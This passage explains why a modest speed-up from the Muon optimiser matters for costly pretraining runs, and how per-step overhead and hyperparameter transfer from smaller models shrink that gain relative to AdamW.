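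A constant-factor speed-up matters more to those who pay for training than a faster convergence rate near the minimum, because it saves compute from the start, and they stop when the budget runs out, long before the faster rate could help. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining made up over 95 per cent of the cost of training DeepSeek V3. Even a 1.1-fold speed-up is valuable on the largest runs. On a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the size of Grok 4's, it would save about $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough for nearly 600 runs like Moonlight's. A developer could instead use the saving to train on more data and get a better model for the same money.

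The time Muon adds to each step reduces the saving. NVIDIA measured the arithmetic speed of its GB300 accelerators when training with Muon and with AdamW. The total speed was slightly higher with Muon, but that total includes Muon's own calculations. If only work on the model is counted, Muon was 2 per cent slower than AdamW for Kimi K2 and 4 per cent slower for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 4 per cent loss, a 1.1-fold speed-up measured in tokens becomes about 1.06-fold in time.

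A gain that small can also disappear if the new optimiser has poor settings. Developers can't search over many settings on their largest model, so they have to predict good values from smaller models. For Muon, they can do this with little extra compute by matching the size of AdamW's updates. A team that already has well-tested AdamW settings would still be risking an expensive run to save a few per cent, unless it also wants the larger batches that Muon and SOAP allow.
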